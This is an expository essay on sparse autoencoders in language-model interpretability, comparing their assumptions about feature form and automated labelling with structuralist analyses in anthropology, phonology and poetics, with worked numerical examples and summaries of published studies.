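Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They made artificial data from features they had defined themselves, so they knew which features the data contained. Their network compressed a list of features **x** into a shorter list **h** = *W***x**, and was trained to reconstruct the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**). Here *W* is a table of learned weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and **b** is a list of learned offsets.

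With five features and two numbers to store them in, how many features the network stored depended on their sparsity, or how often they were absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones, each in its own number, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had numbers.

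The researchers could call superposition the "ground truth" for these toy networks, but they wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They had no settled definition of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this was slightly circular. They did think that some divisions were better than others: cat and car are two features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture.

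### From activation to code and back

If a network stores features in superposition, dictionary learning has to find them by working backwards from the activations, without knowing the directions or the strengths. An SAE does this in two steps. First, its encoder computes a code, with one number for each latent:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢ is the pattern that activates latent *i*, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. A negative offset *c*ᵢ keeps weak matches from activating the latent. The decoder then uses the code as the weights in the sum given earlier:

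**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Training adjusts all the patterns, directions and offsets together to make the following sum as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, uses this version. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖**d**ᵢ‖, because an SAE could otherwise keep the penalty small by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions.

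The penalty determines which decomposition is best when several rebuild an activation equally well. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of 7λ. It is also 5 times the third, which gives a penalty of 5λ, so using the third direction alone is better.

In this worked example, the SAE uses the three triangular directions in both the encoder and the decoder, with **b** = (0, 0), every offset at −0.2 and λ = 0.1. It encodes the activation (1.9, 0.3).

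| Latent | Match with the activation | After the offset | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.89 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.21 | −1.41 | 0 |

The code is (1.7, 0, 0), and the decoder turns it into 1.7 × (1, 0) = (1.7, 0). The copy differs from the original by 0.2 in the first number and 0.3 in the second, so the reconstruction error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, and the total is 0.30. The copy has lost the 0.3 in the second number. That 0.3 could have been noise or part of a feature that this SAE has no latent for, and the researcher can't tell which from the error alone.

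Many later SAEs drop the penalty and set all but the *k* largest latents to zero, where *k* is fixed. If *k* is 1 and the offsets are zero, the same activation gets the code (1.9, 0, 0) and an error of only 0.09, because no penalty shrinks the first latent.

Accurate reconstruction and sparsity resemble Lévi-Strauss's checks of reconstruction and economy. His checks gave no scores, whereas anyone with the model and the SAE can recompute the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active latents. An SAE also has an easier task, because its encoder starts with the whole activation, while Lévi-Strauss wanted to rebuild the whole from a fragment.

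Mathematicians had stronger methods for the same problem, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the SAE partly because it could handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that the stronger methods might recover features "which the model itself cannot access". An SAE's encoder does roughly what one layer of the network can do, so the next layer could plausibly extract whatever the encoder extracts. This makes a latent a better candidate for a unit of the model.

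### What the researcher chooses

An SAE doesn't determine its own size, its sparsity, or the part of the model it works on. The researcher also chooses the activation function, which decides when a latent counts as active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared five kinds of SAE:

- ReLU with a penalty, as above.
- TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents.
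- BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a batch of activations, so that some activations can have more than others.
- HierarchicalTopK, which trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity.
- JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

Published settings differ widely:

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues, main experiment |
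|---|---|---|---|
| Model | one-layer language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-2 |
| Location | the layer's 512 neurons | residual stream, middle layer | residual stream, layer 7 |
| Latents | 512 to 131,072 | about 1, 4 and 34 million | 16,384 |
| Sparsity | penalty | penalty, under 300 active on average | 64 active |

Size affects how much of a layer an SAE captures. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicted text. An SAE with 4,096 latents kept 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 latents and a weak sparsity penalty kept 94.5%.

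Larger SAEs can also have many latents that go unused. In the smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, 2% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the largest, 65% were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. Training SAEs can also take a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

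Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream because it is smaller and so takes less compute to work with. They trained their SAEs on ordinary text, without images or conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Some latents still responded to images of the same things they responded to in text.

Researchers have no agreed test for whether they have chosen good settings for dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues found no satisfactory single measure of quality, so they combined reconstruction error with other signs, including their own inspection of the latents. Templeton and colleagues used the training objective to choose the number of latents and the length of training. They called it "only a proxy" for their real goal, interpretability, and wrote that they wouldn't know if they had struck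 the right balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a much simpler case, small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The researchers had hoped that the error would fall steeply until the dictionary reached a certain size and then level off, which would have suggested a true number of features, but they did not find this pattern.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

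An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computed it. A transcoder takes in the activation before a layer's neurons and predicts their output, again with only a few latents active, so it replaces part of the network's computation with a sparse approximation. Anthropic was experimenting with this idea by January 2024. Its main attraction was that it made connections from one latent to the next easier to trace. Because a network may spread a feature over several layers, crosscoders read the activations of several layers and rebuild all of them from a single set of latents. Both methods still require the researcher to choose a dictionary size and a level of sparsity.

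### What the founding papers showed

The approach began in the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, using only a few components for each patch. It learned components that looked like short edges, each at a particular place and angle. Physiologists recording from animals' brains had already found that cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to much the same patterns. Two very different methods had found similar units, which suggests that the units are natural.

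Researchers then applied sparse methods to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In a 2012 study by Brian Murphy and colleagues, people had to pick out the word that didn't belong from a group in which all the other words scored high on one component. They succeeded 46% of the time with components from a standard method and 92% of the time with sparse ones.

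Two groups applied SAEs to language models at about the same time in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that latents were easier to interpret than neurons or the components found by other methods, and that editing a model through them disrupted it less. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the most detailed case. One of their examples was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly.

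None of the model's neurons matched this latent. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random start, an SAE found a very similar Arabic latent in it (correlation 0.91). They presented these results as evidence that some clear latents exist, and acknowledged that they had picked examples that were easy to analyze.

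It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One of the latents they found responded to mistakes in code. It activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on an attempt to divide by zero. Another latent responded to the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function did so only by calling a second function. As in the smaller model, most latents had no close match among the neurons.

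The best-known latent activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, and more weakly on other landmarks. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a modified model online for 24 hours and announced it in *Golden Gate Claude*. The demonstration did little to support the strong claim, because the researchers had forced the latent far beyond its normal range.

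### What the researchers said about true units

Anthropic publicly announced that it had found "millions of concepts" in Claude's "mind". The technical papers used more careful language and often put "true features" in quotation marks, though the researchers continued to look for such features.

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries split broad latents into narrower ones. They conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return "some idealized set of features", which smaller SAEs summarize more roughly. If this conjecture is right, the strong claim is false of any particular SAE but could be true of the idealized set.

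Three months later, Anthropic's researchers were less sure. They had found interpretable latents in networks that read digits, but "no clear sign" that these were true features "rather than just being clusters of similar data points". They wrote that they saw the same pattern in their work on language models, and left open whether features were "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

Templeton and colleagues considered their experiments in changing latents "compelling evidence" that their interpretations matched how Claude used the latents. They also believed they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude, though they questioned whether that was "even the right frame".

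Klindt and colleagues made a bolder, mathematical case that a network's activations can be enough to identify the true features uniquely, apart from their order. They assumed that a limited number of sparse hidden variables generate the data, and that a network trained well enough represents those variables as directions. They acknowledged that some people find the first assumption controversial, and that nobody knows the true features of real data, so researchers have to use measures of interpretability instead. The argument gives conditions under which dictionary learning would succeed, but does not establish whether language models meet them.

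### Stronger and weaker feature hypotheses

Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguished several ideas that researchers had conflated. Smith used SAEs in interpretability work at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while the strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak hypothesis but that the strong one was much more speculative, because finding many features that are directions doesn't show that there are no other kinds.

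Smith added a third idea, the monosemanticity assumption, which is that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Researchers rely on it whenever they judge latents by how easy they are to interpret. Combined with the strong hypothesis, it implies that a large enough catalogue of latents would completely describe the model.

Several of Smith's counterexamples concern what such a catalogue could miss or get wrong:

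- A network might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large SAE could learn nine latents instead, one for each combination, and its catalogue would be longer but show less of how the network works.
- A network might keep count of how many times it has repeated a step. That number could be a direction and matter a great deal, yet have no clear meaning to someone who saw only the texts that activated it.
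- A chess program might always move knights correctly without storing the rule anywhere. The knowledge would be in how its parts work together, an idea that Smith took from Dennett.

Smith's hypotheses are about how networks store features, so the strong one could be true even if SAEs pick out the wrong directions. But if it is false, an SAE can't recover all of a model's units, because some of them aren't directions. In a later note, Smith judged that the argument had been correct and ahead of a shift away from the strong hypothesis.

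### Use in 2026

Anthropic turned from SAEs to transcoders and crosscoders in its published work in March 2025. It still stands by its earlier results, but with reservations. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic reissued in May 2026, says in its abstract that the researchers lack "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

SAEs remain in wide use elsewhere. Gerasimov and colleagues at T-Tech call them "a central tool in mechanistic interpretability". They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and found that many latents appeared in nearly every run while others almost never recurred. They believe the recurring latents carry most of the information that matters for GPT-2's predictions, and warn that a latent can look interpretable even if a second SAE would not find it.

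## Units whose form is chosen in advance

Lévi-Strauss looked for oppositions and found them in every myth he analysed. An SAE returns a list of directions, whatever activations it trains on. Critics can object to both methods that the analyst fixed the form of the units before looking at the material:

1. The method can describe its material only in units of one form.
2. It produces such a description even when the material's real units have a different form.
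3. Getting such a description is therefore little evidence that the real units have that form.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If a method describes material well only when the material has the right form, a good description is evidence of that form.

### Eight pronouns on a cube

Two-valued features sometimes fit perfectly. In 1962 the anthropologist Harold Conklin analysed the pronouns of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, with three yes-or-no questions: whether the group a pronoun refers to includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is the smallest group that fits those two answers.

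| | Smallest group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker but not hearer | I | we, but not you |
| Hearer but not speaker | you (one person) | you (several people) |
| Speaker and hearer | you and I | we, including you |
| Neither | he or she | they |

The three questions have eight possible sets of answers, and Hanunóo has exactly one pronoun for each. Conklin drew the pronouns as the corners of a cube. The arrangement is informative because each question means the same thing at every corner, which would not generally be true of eight arbitrary words. Conklin also had to find the right third question. If he had asked whether each pronoun was singular or plural, "you and I" would have been an exception because it is the only pronoun for exactly two people.

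In *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Boster calls this the most perfect example of componential analysis and explains why there are so few others. One reason is that, with *N* two-valued features, a language needs 2ᴺ words to name every combination but only 2*N* to name the values themselves. That is 8 words versus 6 for three features, and 64 versus 12 for six. People use pronouns often enough to justify the extra words.

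Boster's deeper reason is that things with independent features don't fall into kinds. Soils, for example, vary gradually in texture and colour, and the two are largely unrelated. The K'ekchi Maya farmers Boster worked with mainly distinguished two soils, good earth and bad earth, depending on whether corn would grow there.

Plants and animals fall into kinds because evolution produces a tree. The features that separate two groups at one split may not matter anywhere else. Beak shape, for example, matters only among birds. Seven two-valued features can distinguish 128 kinds if they are independent, but only eight if each applies at a single split in a tree. Boster finds that vocabularies are much more often organized as trees than by independent features, so an analyst who expects independent features will usually be wrong.

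### Colours and plants

Colours have no obvious divisions. A 1965 psychology textbook presented the spectrum as a continuum that each language divides arbitrarily, a view that Boster says was not supported by any data. The anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay then sent students around the San Francisco Bay Area with colour charts to interview speakers of different languages.

The speakers often disagreed about where one colour ended and the next began, but they agreed much more about the best example of each colour, even across languages. Berlin and Kay therefore defined colour terms by their best examples instead of their boundaries. In 1969 they reported that the basic terms of 20 languages centred on only 11 colours, and that languages added these terms in a fairly regular order. A language with three terms, for example, had words for black, white and red.

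Later researchers revised this scheme several times. Eleanor Rosch found that the Dani of New Guinea, who have two colour terms, use one for white, red and yellow together. The World Color Survey then covered 111 languages, with about 25 speakers of each. Its interviewers showed 330 colour samples one at a time in random order, because the original chart had put similar colours side by side, which encouraged people to mark out connected areas. Boster judges that there is still a universal pattern, though it is more complicated than the original scheme.

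Changing the unit can also reverse a conclusion without any new data. In 1966 Berlin and two colleagues compared the plant names of the Tzeltal Maya with scientific species, taking the smallest named categories as their units. Only 34% of these matched a single species, and the researchers concluded that there was no predictable correspondence. In 1973 they reanalyzed essentially the same data using a broader unit (*corn* rather than *sweet corn* or *popcorn*) and found that Tzeltal and scientific categories corresponded well.

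These cases support the objection, since the form of the unit affected what the researchers found. But the colour research also shows how researchers can discover that a form is wrong. Speakers disagreed about the boundaries between colours, which gave researchers a reason to look for another kind of unit, and a reason to prefer best examples was that speakers agreed on them.

### Sound rules that fit no feature theory

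Two-valued features had their greatest success in phonology, where Mielke (2008) tested them in *The Emergence of Distinctive Features*. Mielke collected 6,077 groups of sounds from grammars of more than 600 language varieties. The sounds in each group either change under a sound rule or make other sounds change. Mielke tested whether a list of feature values, such as "voiced and nasal", could pick out each group from the language's other sounds.

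Mielke tried three sets of features: those of Jakobson, Fant and Halle, those of Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle's *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), and those of the more recent Unified Feature Theory, in which many features have only one value. For each real group of sounds, Mielke drew a random group of the same size from the same language as a control.

| Features | Real groups described | Random groups described |
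|---|---|---|
| Jakobson, Fant and Halle | 59.9% | 5.7% |
| Chomsky and Halle | 71.0% | 7.9% |
| Unified Feature Theory | 63.7% | 4.6% |

All three failed to describe the same 1,498 of the real groups, or 24.65%. (Mielke once writes "more than one quarter", but the counts give slightly less.) One such group is *v*, *s* and *g* in Evenki, a language of Siberia. At the start of a suffix, these sounds become nasal after a nasal consonant, but *d* does not. *g* and *d* differ only in where the tongue blocks the air, so the rule would have to exclude *d* by its place. But *s* is made in the same place as *d*, so the rule would exclude it too.

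The control counts against the second premise of the objection. Chomsky and Halle's features describe real groups nine times as often as random ones, so their success is not automatic. It comes closer to automatic when the analyst has more freedom. An analyst who can join up to three lists, or subtract one from another, can use these features to describe 96% of the real groups, but also 60% of the random ones.

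Some sounds don't clearly fit either value of a feature. To say *l*, for example, a speaker blocks the middle of the mouth and lets air out at the sides. Some Australian languages group *l* with sounds that block the air completely, while the Edoid languages of Nigeria group it with sounds that let the air through. Mielke concludes that speakers learn features from the sound patterns of their language and from physical similarities between sounds, rather than being born with a fixed list of them.

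Lévi-Strauss had no control of this kind. When he found something between the two terms of an opposition, he called it a mediator and kept the opposition. Readers therefore can't tell from his work how often an analyst would find oppositions among randomly chosen story elements. The objection is much stronger against his study of myth than against phonology.

### When one feature implies another

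The objection's first premise is true of SAEs, at least for single latents. Li and colleagues point out that SAEs assume every feature is a one-dimensional direction.

The preference for few active latents causes trouble when features form a tree. Suppose a model has a feature for animals with the direction **p** = (1, 0) and a feature for dogs with the direction **c** = (0, 1). All dogs are animals, so **c** occurs only with **p**. A text about a cat gives the activation **p**, or (1, 0), and a text about a dog gives **p** + **c**, or (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations exactly:

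| Dictionary | Weights for the cat text | Weights for the dog text | Total weight for the dog text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p** and **c** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| **p** and (**p** + **c**)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with **p** and **c** is correct, but it needs two active latents to represent the dog text. The other dictionary needs only one and has a lower total weight, so the sparsity penalty favours it. An SAE limited to one active latent also favours it, because the correct dictionary would lose half of the dog text's activation.

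An encoder can easily produce the wrong code. If the first latent's pattern is (1, −1), it gives 1 for the cat text and 0 for the dog text. This latent looks like an animal latent, but anyone who used it to find where the model represents animals would miss the dogs.

David Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption* (2024), call this feature absorption, because the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction. They proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs. The problem depends on the tree, in which the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature. If it sometimes did, the wrong dictionary could not rebuild the activation (0, 1); the closest it could get would be (0.5, 0.5).

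Feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide broad latents into narrower ones, can have the same cause. An SAE with enough latents could add the animal direction to separate latents for dogs, cats and horses, leaving no general animal latent.

Phonologists faced a similar choice with English nasals. The shortest description of *m* leaves out its voicing, but phonologists could tell from the plural rule that speakers use that voicing.

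Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce absorption. Training requires a small set of latents to rebuild the activation on its own, as must a larger set that includes the small one, and so on. If the smallest set has an animal latent but no dog latent, the animal latent has to respond to dogs as well.

### Circles and curves

A feature may also need more than one dimension. If a model stored the days of the week along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are consecutive days. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles in calculations like finding the day two days after Monday. They found the circles using SAEs, so SAEs can help reveal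 features with several dimensions even though they are designed to represent each feature as a single direction.

An SAE would probably represent such a circle as separate points. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct all seven days, but most days need two active latents, with a total weight of up to 1.41. If there are seven latents, one for each day, every day needs only one active latent, with a weight of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with seven latents, and someone studying them would see the circle only by looking at them together.

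In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. They trained SAEs of five designs, including Matryoshka, on the model's activations. The SAEs spread each curve over many latents that partly repeated one another, whereas ideally a small fixed group of latents would have described it. With calendar years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, while others responded to the decade.

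Bhalla and colleagues don't think this alone is a reason to reject SAEs. If an SAE rebuilds activations accurately, its latents must together preserve the curves. They recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias by grouping latents that tended to activate together or to exclude one another. They also found a curve they hadn't known about, for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they called this grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because many latents respond to several things, which makes the groups less distinct.

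This could also explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that rarely recur between training runs still lie in much the same region of activation space in every run.

Researchers also choose a form in advance when they fit a curve. For days of the week, they usually average the activations for each day and draw a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve fills in the gaps between days whether or not the model uses them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested these gaps in three models and found little in them.

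When researchers moved an activation steadily around the circle of days of the week at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. If the gaps between days represented the time of day, moving the activation from Wednesday halfway to Thursday should make the model predict a later hour for a train on Wednesday, but it changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction away from the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the effect of the preceding words.

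Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model treats the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. An SAE with one latent for each day would capture the states but not their order. Moving the activation at a late layer still changed the output smoothly, so the smooth changes that Bhalla and colleagues reported are weaker evidence for continuous curves than they seem. But weekdays are inherently separate, so the result may not apply to ages or colours.

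### What each design assumes

SAE designs also differ in the kinds of concept they can isolate. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, no flat boundary can separate the concept at 2 from both of the others, so no latent can respond to it alone. TopK SAEs have a different limitation, because they use the same number of latents for every activation even though some concepts need more dimensions than others.

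Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. They scored how well a latent picked out one concept, with 1 as a perfect score. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than about 0.5 on a concept that it couldn't. In another test, on five concepts with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs captured at least 80% of a concept's variation only when they could use more latents than the concept had dimensions.

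They then built an SAE called SpaDE, which compares each activation with a set of learned examples and activates the latents whose examples are closest. Berlin and Kay had made much the same change for colour terms when they replaced boundaries with best examples. SpaDE scored 1 on both concepts in the boundary test. But it assumes that concepts are some distance apart, and it split one of the artificial concepts in two.

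Defenders of SAEs can reply that every method has to assume something about its material. This is true, but it means that the results depend partly on the assumption. The reply is adequate only if researchers can also test the assumption, for example by relaxing it and seeing how much the description improves.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested the assumption that features combine by addition. The motivating example was that surprise means something different with a birthday than with a diagnosis. Claflin trained an SAE on a three-billion-parameter model, then added a component that could use both weighted sums of latents and products of pairs. Reconstruction error fell by 23%, but the weighted sums accounted for 95.5% of the improvement, so the assumption held up fairly well in this test.

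Comparing designs by the concepts they find is harder on real models, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts. When Hindupur and colleagues moved from artificial data to an image model, they scored how well the latents matched ten classes of photograph, such as French horns and tench, a fish. SpaDE did best, but people had chosen those classes, and the model may divide the images differently.

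## Labels supplied by the interpreter

After choosing the form of the units, an analyst still has to say what each one means. Critics of structuralism argued that the analyst supplied much of the meaning at this step. In Lévi-Strauss's chart of the Oedipus myth, "Oedipus kills his father" comes from the story, but "blood relations underrated" is his own phrase. The killing is the opposite of Antigone's burial of her brother only under labels like this.

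### Other names for the Oedipus columns

Lévi-Strauss put Oedipus's marriage in the column for overrated blood relations. But Oedipus doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother, so he can hardly be overrating the relationship. He doesn't know that Laius is his father either. A reader who thought this mattered could put the marriage and the killing together, and rearrange the first two columns like this:

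| Event | Lévi-Strauss's column | Another possible column |
|---|---|---|
| Cadmus looks for Europa | blood relations overrated | obeying an order |
| Oedipus marries Jocasta | blood relations overrated | acting in ignorance |
| Antigone buries Polynices | blood relations overrated | defying an order |
| The Spartoi kill one another | blood relations underrated | fighting between brothers |
| Oedipus kills Laius | blood relations underrated | acting in ignorance |
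| Eteocles kills Polynices | blood relations underrated | fighting between brothers |

The events are the same, and the columns still form an opposition, now between obeying an order (in the usual story, Cadmus's father sends him to find Europa) and defying one. But the columns are no longer about valuing relatives too much or too little, so they don't support Lévi-Strauss's conclusion that the myth is about whether people are born from one parent or two.

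Of Lévi-Strauss's three checks, economy favours his arrangement, which covers six events with two names instead of four. But the single name "dealings between relatives" would be even more economical, since it covers all six. He gave no rule for how broad a name could be, so his method offered no clear reason to reject the four-name arrangement.

### What grammar doesn't supply

The analysis of "Les Chats" started with features that are easier to check, because anyone who knows French can tell whether a noun is plural. In his 1966 reply, Riffaterre accepted that the patterns were there but, as *Structuralist Poetics* explains, denied that they all contributed to the poem's effect. He wrote that a grammatical analysis can't give a reader "more than the grammar of the poem".

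Bersani (1972), who found this critique convincing, quoted two of its examples. One concerns plural endings, which Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss had assumed always relate to actual plurality and what it meant to Baudelaire. But French speakers nearly always put *ténèbres* (darkness) in the plural, so its ending need not suggest plurality.

The other example was the word "feminine". A French rhyme is feminine if it ends in a mute *e*, whatever the gender of the noun, so *maison* (house), a feminine noun, makes a masculine rhyme. Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss saw a paradox in this and connected it with what they saw as the cats' androgyny. Riffaterre objected that they had taken technical terms literally and given them "esthetic and even ethical values". There would have been no paradox if French critics had called the two kinds of rhyme long and short.

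Riffaterre proposed checking patterns against the responses of many readers, whom he collectively called the "superreader". They included Baudelaire, earlier commentators on the poem, a Larousse dictionary and other informants. Riffaterre recorded which places in the poem drew a response but set aside the explanations, because people who notice the same phrase often explain it differently. His evidence about where the poem affected readers therefore didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of it.

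Riffaterre chose the readers who made up his superreader, which weakened it as a check. He even included Jakobson and Lévi-Strauss, but only where they "deviate from the method". The handbook entry *Reader* classes the superreader as an interpretive device, unlike the real readers other researchers have studied.

### Symmetry in ordinary prose

*Roman Jakobson's verbal analysis of poetry* (Werth, 1976) quotes Jakobson's claim that any exhaustive and unbiased description of a poem's grammar would reveal "unexpected, striking symmetries". The critic Jonathan Culler replied in *Structuralist Poetics* (1975) that the procedure would reveal symmetries in almost any text, because grammar has so many categories that an analyst can always find one with a suitable distribution. Culler demonstrated this by finding similar patterns in a passage of Jakobson's own prose.

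Four stanzas can form two pairs in three ways: first half and second half, odd and even, or outer and inner. Jakobson used all three, so any grammatical category that occurs in exactly two of the stanzas will fit one of his divisions. If a category has an even chance of occurring in each stanza, independently of the others, the chance that it occurs in exactly two is 6/16, or 37.5%. An analyst who checks 40 such categories should expect to find about 15 symmetries by chance.

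In "Subliminal Verbal Patterning in Poetry" (1970), Jakobson had already argued that poets and readers can use verbal patterns without being aware of them. One of his examples was the Russian poet Velimir Khlebnikov, who realized only later that the opening of his poem "The Grasshopper" contained each of four sounds exactly five times. This example shows that a poet can produce a pattern without noticing it, but the pattern could also be one of the coincidences we would expect if Culler is right.

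The defence is reasonable in principle, since English speakers follow the plural rule without being able to state it. But Berko showed that children followed that rule by giving them a new word to make plural. To support Jakobson, someone would have needed a comparable experiment, such as changing a pattern in a poem and seeing whether readers responded differently.

### How a language model labels a latent

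Most SAEs have too many latents for people to label by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model label single neurons, and researchers soon used the same approach for latents. Automatic interpretation has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and the SAE, and record where the latent activates and how strongly.
2. Show a language model, called the explainer, some of the excerpts that activate the latent most. It writes a short label, such as "text in Arabic script".
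3. Give the label to a second language model, the judge, along with new excerpts. The judge doesn't see the activations.
4. Have the judge predict the activations from the label, and compare its predictions with the record.

Researchers have used several versions of the last step:

| Method | What the judge does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts how strongly each token activates the latent | correlation with the real activations |
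| Detection | picks out the excerpts that contain an activating token | how well it separates them from the rest |
| Fuzzing | looks at excerpts with some tokens marked, and says whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent | how well it separates correct markings from wrong ones |

Detection and fuzzing scores are often reported as an AUROC, which runs from 0 to 1, with guessing at 0.5. For fuzzing, the AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen wrong one.

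The explainer and the judge can be copies of the same model, so they may describe text in the same way. But agreement between them isn't enough for a good score, because the correct answers come from the recorded activations. For example, if the explainer labels the Arabic latent "poetry", the judge will choose poems in English and miss news reports in Arabic.

Lévi-Strauss never tested his column names in this way. He could have given another person the four names and the cards from an unfamiliar version of the myth, and seen whether that person sorted them as he would have. Instead, he decided for himself that the suicide and the blinding would fit.

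A good score means the label predicts where the latent activates in unseen text, but another label might predict it equally well. Suppose a latent activates only on mentions of dogs, and the explainer labels it "animals". The test uses 50 excerpts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. If one in 200 of the random excerpts mentions some other animal, the judge will average 0.25 mistakes in 100 answers, so "animals" scores 99.75%, while the correct label, "dogs", scores 100%. Researchers could separate the two labels by including excerpts about cats and horses, but they would first have to think of "dogs" as an alternative.

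### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

An explainer may also write a good label for a latent that reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia, a family of public language models. (A transformer is the type of network used for most language models.) They trained SAEs on five versions of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

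| Version | Vector the model starts from for each token | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Before training | random | random |
| Randomized | random | random |
| Randomized, with learned vectors | learned | random |
| Noise control | a new random vector every time the token appears | learned |

For the two randomized versions, the researchers drew random parameters with the same average and spread as the learned ones. Each SAE was a TopK SAE that used 32 latents at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and judged them, mostly by fuzzing.

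In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations with broadly similar accuracy for the trained and random versions. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

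Labels for a random network can be accurate because the network still treats each word consistently. Suppose the input is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is a list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and *D* is a table of the features' directions. If a layer multiplies this by a table of random weights *W*, the result is (*WD*)**z**. The directions change but the sparse strengths do not, so an SAE may still recover them. The noise control removes this consistency by giving the same word a new vector each time it appears.

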